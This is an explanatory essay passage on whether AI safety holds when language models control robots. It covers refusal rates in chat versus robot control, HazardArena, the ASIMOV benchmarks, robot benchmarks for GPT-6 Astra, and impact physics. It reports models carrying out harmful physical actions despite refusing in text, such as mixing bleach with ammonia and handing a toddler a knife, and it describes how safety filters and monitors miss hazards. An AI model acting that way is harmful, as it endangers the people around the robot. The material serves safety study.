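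California also restricts what the trucks can carry and where they can drive. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* bars them from carrying oversize loads, bulk liquids, hazardous cargo that needs a warning placard and, with a few exceptions, passengers. Ordinary household cleaning products are allowed, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Driverless trucks must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless the road is on a direct route to somewhere like a depot, which keeps them away from most homes and schools. These limits reduce the harm a failure could do while its probability is still uncertain. They may change, because the Teamsters union has promised to challenge the rules in court and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

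## Checking whether safe behaviour survives the move into a robot

California's limits on cargo and roads reduce the harm a truck can do, however its software behaves. Someone who puts a robot in a kitchen usually has to rely on the robot's model as well. Chat tests mostly cover one of the three safety properties a robot needs, so people may trust the robot too much because its language model has a good safety record in chat.

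The robot should refuse a harmful instruction, such as one to stab somebody. It should also recognize when an ordinary instruction is dangerous in its surroundings. For example, if someone asks it to put a can on the burner, it should notice that the can holds compressed air. It should keep its force, speed and distance from people within limits during every task, including harmless ones.

Chat training mainly teaches a model to refuse. Developers reward it for declining harmful requests, and the wording of those requests usually makes the harm clear. The model gets less practice at recognising hazards, because it rarely has to notice physical details such as which objects are near a stove. It gets almost no practice at staying within physical limits. It may know how fast a robot arm can safely move near a person, but that knowledge alone doesn't keep the arm within that speed.

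### The same models in chat and at the controls

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* measured how much less often seven general-purpose models refuse instructions when they control a robot. It used five tasks on a two-armed robot. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The other instructions sounded more ordinary, such as one to put a black brick, which was actually a lithium power bank, into a pot of water. The table gives the refusal rates in text and in simulation.

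| What the model had to do | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Give a user step-by-step instructions in text | 73% |
| Write a plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program for the robot | 25% |
| Command the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Command the grippers, with a list of the objects as well | 18% |
| Command the joints, using camera images | 19% |

On the real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials with gripper commands. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused in none of its trials on the robot.

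The models had no robot training for these tasks, so motor training can't explain the drop. Missing information can't explain it either, because the object list didn't help. Given the same list in text, the models refused the power-bank task in 68 of 70 samples, but they never refused it when they controlled the robot. This may be because a request for a plan draws attention to the outcome, while a robot controller has to keep choosing the next small movement.

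The most common failure in the transcripts was misidentifying the object. But Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. The models also seldom reconsidered once they had started, and only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through a task. Each task had only one wording, so the exact percentages may not hold for other requests, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

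### What motor training does to the language model

Training that improves a VLA's grasp can also damage its ability to answer questions about what it sees. *ChatVLA* (2025) uses the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where robot training overwrites the links between images and words. The name suggests that the network may still contain the knowledge but can no longer retrieve it from images.

The action expert, the smaller network that produces the motor commands, can add to the damage. Its parameters start out random, so its early errors are large. In ordinary training, those errors also adjust the vision-language model, to suit a component that doesn't work yet. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes blocking those errors, as π0.7's training does. Wherever the action expert reads the vision-language model's internal features $x$, the training software applies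 a stop-gradient operator, $\text{sg}$:

$$\text{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0$$

The action expert receives the same numbers as before, but the zero derivative stops its errors from reaching the parameters that produced them.

According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), models trained with knowledge insulation retain their ability to follow language. That isn't evidence that they retain any caution, and a robot that follows instructions better may also carry out harmful ones more reliably.

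Another remedy is co-training, which mixes ordinary questions about images and text into the robot data. *Actions as Language* (2025) found that π0.5, which was co-trained, still did poorly on most visual question answering tests, and concluded that co-training is no guarantee against forgetting.

These studies measured general abilities. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) comes closer to measuring a loss of safety. The researchers added a reason to each instruction in five simulated kitchen tasks. Some reasons were harmless, and others implied, stated or bluntly announced that the user meant to hurt someone. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless instructions using only the model's internal activity.

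The probe's score is how often it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. When the user stated the harm directly, the probe scored 1.00 on both vision-language models. On the robot policies built from those models, it scored 0.80 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.83 for π0.5. The drop was larger when the instruction only implied the harm.

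This is evidence that robot training makes harmful intent harder to read inside the model, but not that the model has lost the information, which may have moved or changed form. Both policies also had extra training on a narrow set of simulated tasks, which could have caused much of the drop.

These VLAs output only movements and can't decline in words, which rules out the more direct test of comparing how often a model refuses before and after motor training. Failure to act can't be counted as refusal either, because a robot may fail for other reasons. OpenVLA-OFT completed 19 of 20 runs with the plain instruction but none of the 560 runs with a reason added, even when the reason was harmless. Apparently the extra sentence itself caused the failures, yet a test with only harmful requests would have given the model a perfect safety score. π0.5 still worked with the extra sentence, and it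 completed about 95% of the tasks even when the user stated the harm.

### Safe and dangerous versions of the same movement

*HazardArena*, from April 2026, uses paired tasks to distinguish caution from incompetence. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a stovetop, using much the same movement. If a policy can do the safe version but stops short in the dangerous one, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

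The benchmark has 51 scenarios covering seven kinds of hazard, including fire, chemicals, injury and loss of privacy. For the main experiment, the researchers chose ten pairs and trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of only the safe versions. They recorded whether each robot approached the object, whether it reached the point where harm was imminent, and whether it finished.

As training went on, the policies got better at both the safe tasks and the dangerous ones. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. It reached the point of imminent harm in 61% of the dangerous runs, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed nearly half of the runs that got that far.

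The researchers then ran π0 on a real Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction and harmless stand-ins for the hazards. It completed 46.0% of the safe trials and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. If the two versions were equally difficult, caution lowered the completion rate by at most 6.4 percentage points. When instructed to hand an object to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the robot completed 89% of the trials with safe objects and 82% of those with dangerous ones.

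As a simple remedy, the researchers added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot received a dangerous instruction, moved towards the object and then returned to its starting position. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell to 0.4% (2 in 500 trials), while success on the safe tasks stayed about the same.

With two failures in 500 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.3%. But the refusal demonstrations came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so this bound doesn't cover hazards the robot never practised refusing. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked and sounded alike, which suggests the policy had partly learned to recognize particular scenes.

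### Why safety depends on the scene

Robey and colleagues argued in *Beyond Alignment*, published in Science Robotics in 2026, that robots need context-aware safety as well as the general alignment training that chat models receive. In *HazardArena*'s summary of the argument, the risk of an action depends on the instruction, the object, the user and the scene. Handing scissors to an adult is helpful but handing them to a toddler is dangerous, though the arm moves in much the same way. If the argument is right, testing the model alone cannot establish that a robot is safe.

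Better vision would help a well-aligned model work out the context for itself, since misidentified objects were the most common failure when chat models controlled the robot. It wouldn't be enough, though, because models that had read the labels still tried to mix the chemicals. Some of the context also isn't visible; for example, Karne and Balaji's stove looks the same whether the user wants to cook dinner or burn someone.

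The robot's state is part of the context too. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) considers a robot that has to abandon a task while holding a bottle. Keeping hold of the bottle is safer than opening the gripper. The right way to stop also depends on the body. A table-mounted arm can freeze, but a humanoid that froze mid-step would fall over, and a drone that cut its motors would drop.

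Sometimes stopping is the wrong response. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that many household risks develop while a robot is carrying out a harmless instruction. If a towel slips onto a hot burner, a robot that only stops moving leaves the towel there.

All of these failures can happen without an attacker, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also reviews research showing that people can manipulate language-controlled robots into unsafe actions.

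### DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has been testing how well models recognize physical hazards since March 2025, when *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark. The benchmark asks models safety questions about scenes described in text and shown in images. The same month, *Gemini Robotics* (2025) cited the benchmark results as "initial assurances" that the safety standards of DeepMind's other models also applied to its robot models.

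Six months later, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), from the same company, gave reasons for more caution. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, revealed a gap between models' performance on text and on images or video, and another in how well they stayed within the limits of a particular robot body. Small models and those with less time to think typically did worse, but robots often need such models because they have to react quickly.

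In July 2026, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and passes each step to a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether such a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores for the benchmark.

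DeepMind did publish a chart of results on two other safety tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software company's blog, gives the figures as follows:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

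ER 1.6, a specialist robotics model from April 2026, did far worse on both tests than two general-purpose models. Specializing in robots evidently doesn't make a model safe around them. The new scores show that DeepMind fixed much of the problem within months, at least on its own tests.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, reports that ER 2 follows content rules about as well as the chat model it was built from, so refusal in text seems to have survived the extra training. But ER 2 outputs text, and these rules concern harmful content, so the result doesn't show how a robot arm it directs will behave.

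*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the model stopping a humanoid when a person came near and resuming once the area was clear. This behaviour is useful, but too slow and unreliable to be the only protection. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers the last metre in about 0.6 seconds. According to Utomo, the model's streaming interface accepts at most one image a second, so a person could cross that metre between two images.

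In its official description of ER 2, Google DeepMind tells customers not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says of the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and that the company hasn't tested its models on every make of robot.

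### The same speed on a heavier machine

Physical limits depend most on the robot's body. Suppose engineers move a policy from an arm with 3 kg of moving mass to a machine with 60 kg, and both move at 1 metre a second. The kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, rises from 1.5 to 30 joules. To bring it back to 1.5 joules, the heavier machine would have to slow down by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, to about 0.22 metres a second.

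How much of that energy a person absorbs depends on whether the part of the body it hits can move away. If a robot of moving mass $m_r$ hits a body part of mass $m_p$ and the two end up moving together, the energy that goes into the impact is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_r\,m_p}{m_r+m_p}\,v^2$$

For a free hand weighing 0.6 kg, this gives 0.25 joules with the light arm and 0.30 with the heavy machine. For a 40 kg torso, it gives 1.4 and 12 joules. The full factor of 20 applies when the machine pins someone against a wall or table. These figures leave out the motors, which may keep pushing after contact. Someone installing a heavier machine should therefore look especially for places where it could trap a person.

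The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (revised in 2025), takes a similar approach. Where a robot may touch people during normal work, the standard limits the force and pressure of contact for each part of the body. These limits are the same for every robot, but how fast a robot can move without exceeding them depends on the robot and its tool. The tool matters because a narrow or sharp one concentrates the same force on a smaller area.

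Other standards grade how reliably a safety function has to work. Industrial robots are commonly required to meet performance level d of ISO 13849-1, which allows a safety function to average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. ER 2's score for detecting people isn't measured in failures per hour, but a model that is wrong in one out of 14 test cases is clearly not reliable enough to serve as that kind of safety function.

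These limits need to be checked separately from task success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes tests in which simulated policies with success rates above 90% behaved unsafely in 18–28% of runs. For example, a robot can put a coffee pot in the right place but hit something on the way.

### What engineers have to redo for each body

One remedy is to put safety into the training itself. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a 2025 method, SafeVLA, that uses reinforcement learning to constrain a VLA's actions while maintaining its general performance. Constrained training of this kind usually solves

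$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward for doing the task, $J_C$ the expected cost of unsafe events such as collisions, and $d$ the most cost the engineers will accept. Ordinary training might accept a few more collisions in return for a higher success rate, but here the policy has to keep the average cost below $d$. An average can still hide a rare, serious accident, and it comes from one body in one set of scenes.

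The other remedies work outside the policy. A safety filter can check the instruction and the scene, or the movement just before the robot makes it. Hardware and controller limits cap the robot's force and speed regardless of what the policy commands.

| Safeguard | What can carry over to a new body | What engineers have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal demonstrations | The list of dangerous instructions and scenes | The movements that make up a refusal, and the training |
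| Constrained training | The definition of an unsafe event | The training, and the measurement of its cost |
| Filter on instructions and scenes | Most of the model that judges them | Tests with the new cameras, and a safe way to stop |
| Filter on movements | The method of checking | The robot's shape, mass, joint limits and stopping distance |
| Hardware and controller limits | The limits on contact with people | Every setting, and the measurements of force and speed |

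Filters on instructions and scenes need the least new work, but current ones miss too much. *HazardArena* tested a separate vision-language model that watched the robot and froze it when the model classified the task as dangerous. The model caught 77% of the dangerous scenes on average and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away valuables. Karne and Balaji found that text filters caught most requests that stated the harm but few that only implied it, although people usually recognized both.

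Even this filter depends somewhat on the robot's body. The vision-language model updated its output about every 20 control steps. That would be every 0.4 seconds on a robot that takes 50 commands a second, but only once a second on the heavier UR5e pair, which takes 20.

Hardware limits need the most new work, but engineers can keep them when replacing the AI model, as long as the machine and its tools stay the same. The limits also still apply when the policy meets a situation nobody foresaw. They can't prevent harm that doesn't depend on force or speed, such as gently pouring bleach into ammonia, so the robot still needs a filter or a policy that recognizes the hazard.

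*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered system of this kind, from reasoning about hazards down to collision avoidance. Layers protect people best when they fail for different reasons. A filter built from a chat model may miss the same hazards as a policy built from a similar model, but a force limit doesn't depend on either model.

On a new robot body, engineers should therefore measure contact forces with the actual tool and load, and test stopping the robot while it is holding something. They should also repeat the paired safe and dangerous tasks. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of household hazards, includes safe scenes as well as dangerous ones, which shows whether a robot avoids harm only by refusing to act.

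## Judging what robot results say about general-purpose AI models

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it mainly promoted the model's skill at computer work. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how people soon used it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, slice cucumbers and drive a car around a parking lot. A model's score on an unfamiliar robot may partly reflect how general the model is, but it also depends on how the model gives commands, how long it can think and what other software helps it.

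### Astra on arms it had never controlled

Fan and colleagues tested Astra on randomly generated simulated arms, which are very unlikely to have been in its training data. They ran it at its highest thinking setting on three kinds of task: picking, picking and placing, and opening. Astra chose a new movement every five control steps, up to 200 times, for a maximum of 1,000 steps. Its scores at 200 and 500 steps show what it had achieved by those points in the same runs.

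| Steps allowed | GPT-6 Astra | OmniAct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6% | 43.9% |
| 500 | 41.1% | 64.7% |
| 1,000 | 54.8% | – |

OmniAct has only 400 million parameters, but it had a joint map and training on generated arms. The robot models without that preparation did far worse than Astra. On the same kinds of task, π0.5 succeeded 10.1% of the time in 500 steps, and the better of two versions of MolmoAct2 succeeded 8.0% of the time. So a general model can work better with an unfamiliar arm than a model built for robots.

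The published margins of error imply that Astra ran only 73 episodes, with 30 successes after 500 steps and 40 after 1,000. At 500 steps, Astra scored 23.6 points below OmniAct, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Astra's score at 1,000 steps was still 9.9 points below OmniAct's at 500, but this gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22 points. OmniAct might also have improved with more steps.

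Fan and colleagues observed that Astra keeps retrying with different solutions, which probably explains much of its gain from the extra steps. Retrying is useful on an unfamiliar body, where the first attempt is likely to be slightly wrong. But it helped some tasks much more than others. Of the ten additional successes, six were in opening, three in picking and placing, and only one in picking. After 1,000 steps, Astra still hadn't picked up most of the objects it had failed to pick up in the first 500.

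Retrying is also riskier outside a simulator, where a failed attempt can break something. And a limit on steps doesn't count thinking time, because the simulation stops while the model thinks. According to Williams, Astra pauses for seconds between movements. If each pause lasted five seconds, 200 decisions would take nearly 17 minutes.

### Good at the puzzle, poor at the movement

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with 40 robot policies on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, while the best of the 40 policies averaged 19.3%. The table shows some of the tasks with the largest differences.

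| Task | Astra | Best robot policy on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging digits to make the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Solving an equation with objects | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Stacking blocks as instructed | 40.0% | 2.7% |
| Building a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Inserting tubes | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4.0% | 42.0% |

Astra did well when the hard part of a task was working out what to do, but badly when the hard part was the movement. While building a tower, for example, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one. The comparison with the robot policies somewhat favours Astra, because only Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

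Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, designed a simulated benchmark that involves little puzzle-solving and mainly tests movement. Its tasks require precise alignment, or turning and moving an object at the same time. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of trials. On real robots, it handled basic picking and placing reliably, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it failed some of the more constrained tasks every time.

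These results don't apply to language models in general. With the same interface on RoboDojo, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials, about a twenty-fifth of Astra's rate. A conclusion drawn from GPT-5.5 about language models and robots would have been out of date within months.

### Three ways for a general model to control a robot

In all of these tests, Astra chose each movement itself. A general model can also direct a specialist policy, or build a controller that then works without the model.

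| Route | What the general model does | What a new body requires |
|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | Chooses each movement | A model that can work out how to move that body |
| Directing a policy | Chooses the next subtask or corrects the target | A specialist policy that already works on that body |
| Engineering a controller | Writes the control software or runs the training | Time, tests and usually a simulator |

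Having a general model direct a learned policy uses the model's strengths and avoids some of its weaknesses. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra corrected the targets of the learned policy π0.5 and set up contact with objects before π0.5 took over. Together, they succeeded 48% of the time on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Astra struggled to directly coordinate the fingers of a multi-fingered hand, but it succeeded in five of ten trials when combined with a learned policy.

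A specialist policy can also run on the robot itself. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher whom Williams interviewed, thinks Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. Williams notes that Astra is also far too large to run on board, so a robot would probably still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually do both reasoning and movement.

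Anthropic's robot dog experiments are examples of engineering a controller. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who weren't robotics experts formed two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other. At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the job alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

*Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On average, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling,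 since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

The program still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but without enough control. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as developing a policy for the motors. The project therefore shows that Claude can learn to use a robot that already walks, which is different from teaching a new robot to walk.

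NVIDIA's *How to Train a Cross-Embodiment Robot Navigation Policy with AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to adapt a policy to a new robot. It starts with a navigation policy that learned from demonstrations on one type of robot. Reinforcement learning then trains a second policy that corrects the first one's commands:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{correction}}$$

The second policy learns only the correction, so it doesn't have to learn navigation from scratch. A coding agent checks the software, prepares the simulated scenes, starts the training and compares the results. A person has to approve the scene, a short trial run and the final choice of policy. The example uses Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

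The coding agent isn't used once the robot is running, so its slowness doesn't matter. Engineers can also test the finished policy as they would any other. NVIDIA's tutorial explains a procedure and doesn't measure how often an agent can complete it on an unfamiliar robot.

Some tests mix these routes. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), language models control a simulated Unitree G1. Each model gets five practice episodes per task, then attempts the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

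### Changing only the surrounding software

Even when a model acts directly, other software controls its inputs, its memory and how its outputs become movements. In *RoboFoundry*, Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026) kept each model fixed and let it improve this software. After a failed run, the system looks for a cause, such as poor planning or a forgotten detail, and proposes a change to its notes or skills. It keeps the change if a new run succeeds. It adds a more general rule to its permanent instructions only if it judges that the rule would also have helped with past failures on other tasks.

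One of these changes was to the planning instructions, which originally allowed the model to plan up to 20 actions at once. The revised instructions were to plan one or two, look again after moving, and go closer if an object was out of reach. A model that had kept trying to pick up a bottle of cleanser from too far away could then complete the task. A few lines of advice fixed a failure that had looked like poor understanding of space.

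On EmbodiedBench, which has 1,128 simulated tasks, the improved software raised GPT-5.5's average success rate from 56.9% to 72.7%. Astra scored 71.9% with the original software and 78.0% with the improved version. Starting from GPT-5.5 with the original software, improving the software raised the success rate about as much as switching to Astra.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit on new tasks, because the system learned from the same episodes that produced its score. The score includes early failures, but later attempts benefited from the feedback. On household tasks in EmbodiedBench's Habitat environment, GPT-5.5's score rose from 64.0% to 88.7%. On 50 Habitat tasks that Liang and colleagues kept out of the learning process, it levelled off at 74.0%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that less than half of the gain carried over.

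Even with the improved software, handling objects remained the weakest area, at 45.9% for GPT-5.5 and 54.9% for Astra. On a real two-armed robot, GPT-5.5 directed π0.5 in a nesting-doll task and succeeded in seven of ten trials, compared with three for π0.5 alone.

*Butter-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs, removes most of the motor difficulty. A language model controls a wheeled robot that has to deliver butter to someone. The model can tell the robot to drive a certain distance, turn, take a photo or go to a point on a map, and can exchange messages with people. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with multi-step spatial planning and with social understanding, such as waiting for the person to take the butter.

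Poor motor control can't explain much of that gap, since other software handled the movement. But the scores date from October 2025, before GPT-5.5 or Astra was released, so they are a poor guide to current models. The robot's body also stayed the same throughout, so the benchmark provides little evidence about transfer between machines.

### Does general intelligence include the body?

Ai and colleagues argue that general embodied intelligence requires learning that accumulates across different bodies. In their view, intelligence is what persists while the machines it controls wear out and get replaced. They compare robotics with computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Links that a model learns from experience may similarly replace engineered links between robots, such as a shared gripper command.

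This is a claim about embodied intelligence. That every generally intelligent system must be able to control a body is a further claim, and definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) disagree about it. Under a well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system counts as general only if it can, among other things, use suitable robotic hardware to assemble a detailed model car. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", without specifying how much of that work must be physical.

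Other definitions of AGI don't require physical skill. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) argues that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares an AI's cognitive abilities with those of a well-educated adult. It excludes motor skills to measure the mind rather than the quality of its actuators.

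The best argument for the cognitive definitions is that people who are paralysed don't lose their general intelligence. Robot results still matter under these definitions, because Morris and colleagues count the ability to learn new tasks as essential, and an unfamiliar body is a demanding test of learning. A model could pass that test despite moving clumsily at first, but if it stayed just as clumsy after an explanation and plenty of practice, it would be harder to call general, even by a cognitive definition.

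A third position is that failures on new bodies reflect missing data, not a limit of the method. Ai and colleagues point out that language models are trained on the same languages in different texts, whereas every robot body gives a policy a different "vocabulary" of sensations and movements. The RoboDojo results fit this explanation. Policies trained on robot movements did best at inserting, pouring and stacking, so a neural network can evidently learn these skills from experience. GPT-5.5 to Astra also brought improvement, so it is risky to call today's failures permanent.

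Neither result shows that more data would be enough for a model like Astra. The robot policies use different networks and act much faster than Astra does. A model that takes several seconds to respond will miss a moving object, however accurately it analyzes the motion. Fixing some of Astra's failures may therefore require a faster model, or a specialist policy working alongside it.

### What a failure on a new body shows

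A failure shows that a model isn't general only if a general system would have succeeded with the same information, commands and time, and people often wouldn't. Physical Intelligence's experienced operators failed to fold about one shirt in five on an arm they hadn't used for that task, and we wouldn't call them less generally intelligent for it. People stand out for how quickly they improve.

A better test is therefore to give the model what it may be missing and measure how much of the lost performance returns:

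$$R = \frac{S_{\text{informed}} - S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{familiar}} - S_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{new}}$ is the success rate on the new body without help, $S_{\text{informed}}$ is the rate with extra information, and $S_{\text{familiar}}$ is the rate after full experience with that body. If $R$ is close to 1, the model mainly lacked information. If $R$ is close to 0, the information didn't help, or the model couldn't use it.

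Two earlier results give values of $R$ for specialist policies. Six-rotor drones succeeded 38% of the time without a description and 85% with one, while policies trained on a single drone succeeded 98% of the time, so $R$ is 47/60, or 0.78. The WidowX arm succeeded 12% of the time without recordings, 50% with them and 75% at best, so $R$ is 0.60. Both policies had learned during training to use this kind of information, which gave them an advantage over a general model that first receives it in a prompt.

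An experimenter could give Astra a description of the arm in one set of trials and a short history of the arm's movements in another. Astra could produce the history by moving each joint slightly and recording the result, much as RAPTOR infers a drone's dynamics from flight. A third set of trials should include a description of the wrong arm. If Astra performed as well with that description as with the correct one, it would not be using the description.

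Most published tests have instead given Astra demonstrations of the task. In 340 matched trials, Zhang and colleagues found no overall benefit from a single demonstration. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), ten demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. These results are weak evidence that Astra can't learn from experience, because a demonstration mainly shows what to do, which Astra often understood already, and gives less information about why a gripper stopped a centimetre too high.

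Some evidence suggests that Astra can learn from its own movements. Zhang and colleagues describe trials in which something disturbed the scene and Astra corrected its actions after seeing the results. They selected these examples, so the trials don't show how common such corrections are. They also caution that Astra's failures don't show whether it lacks physical knowledge or is limited by its vision or action interface.

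One way to check the interface is to have people use it. They would see the same still images, type the gripper's next position as numbers, and wait several seconds between movements. If they also failed to insert the tubes, the interface would be the likely problem. If they soon learned to do it and Astra didn't, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit in Astra.

Suppose Astra failed even with the correct description, a history of its movements, plenty of practice and an interface that people could use. That would be good evidence that it can't adapt to that body without further training. Further training might still teach it to, so the result wouldn't establish a limit of the method. The failure would also have to recur across many bodies to support a claim about generality.

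### What a success on a new body shows

Controlling a new body doesn't prove that a model is general either, because in many tests other software handles most of the body. Astra's RoboDojo interface accepts a target for the gripper, and ordinary software works out the joint angles, plans the path and rejects impossible targets. If Astra succeeded on a second arm through the same interface, much of that success would be due to the software. Giving Astra direct control of the joints would show how much the software contributed.

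A robot's body may also be less new to a general model than it seems. Manuals, videos and code for popular robots such as the Unitree G1 are widely available online, and the model may have trained on them. This knowledge is useful, but it won't help with a custom-built machine, so randomly generated arms are a better test of generality, even if a buyer cares more about popular robots.

Success on some tasks doesn't establish success on others. Someone who knew only that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 61 of 100 humanoid episodes would probably expect, wrongly, that it could get at least some laundry into the machine. Because robot skills develop unevenly, a buyer needs results for the particular kind of movement, on a machine that demands similar speed and precision.

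A model that can control a new robot body won't necessarily do so safely. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that current Claude models nearly always behaved well in text but did so much less often when controlling a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs.

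## Judging whether capability and safety will hold in other high-stakes uses

Most high-stakes uses of language models involve no robot. The same model may write software for a bank, prescribe a drug or help run a power grid, and its developers will have tested it on only some of that work. Robot policies that worked well on one machine sometimes failed completely on another, and a hospital differs from a chat window at least as much as one robot arm differs from another. This suggests, by analogy, that a good record in chat or coding is weak evidence of how a model will perform in medicine or infrastructure.

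### The same interface with different stakes

The analogy is weakest at the interface. Joint angles mean something different on every robot arm, but a sentence, a blood-test result or a line of code means much the same wherever a model is used. A language model given a new job therefore avoids much of the difficulty of moving a skill to a new robot body. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, for example, Claude did well at the coding and badly at controlling the ball.

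Tools can bring back some of the difficulty of transfer. The same command can have different effects on different systems, as it did with the WidowX arm's controllers. Restarting a computer does no harm on a test machine but may stop the pumps at a water plant. Safe behaviour can also depend on the interface, since chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when their outputs controlled a robot.

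Even if the interface doesn't change at all, the consequences of an error may. The earlier formula for expected harm, $p \times c$, counts every failure, but people catch some failures in time. If $r$ is the share they catch and put right before any harm occurs, the expected harm per use is

$$H = p\,(1-r)\,c$$

Suppose a model gets 5% of its software changes wrong, and tests and reviewers catch 95% of those errors. One change in 400 causes trouble. If the same model sends commands to a power grid and still gets 5% wrong, but operators have time to catch only 20% of the errors, one command in 25 causes trouble. The expected harm per action is 16 times as high, even if each failure does no more damage than before.

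| Use | What a serious error can do | Time to decide | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Anything from a failed test to an outage | Usually hours or days | Good before release |
| Prescribing acne cream | Usually irritate the skin | Days | Good, because the patient can stop using it |
| Prescribing a heart drug | Kill the patient | Minutes to days | Sometimes none |
| Running a power grid | Cut off thousands of people at once | Seconds to minutes in an emergency | Poor once the command takes effect |

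Time pressure gives people less chance to catch a model's errors. It may also cause more errors, since models with less time to think typically did worse on DeepMind's tests of physical hazards.

### When competence carries over and the goal doesn't

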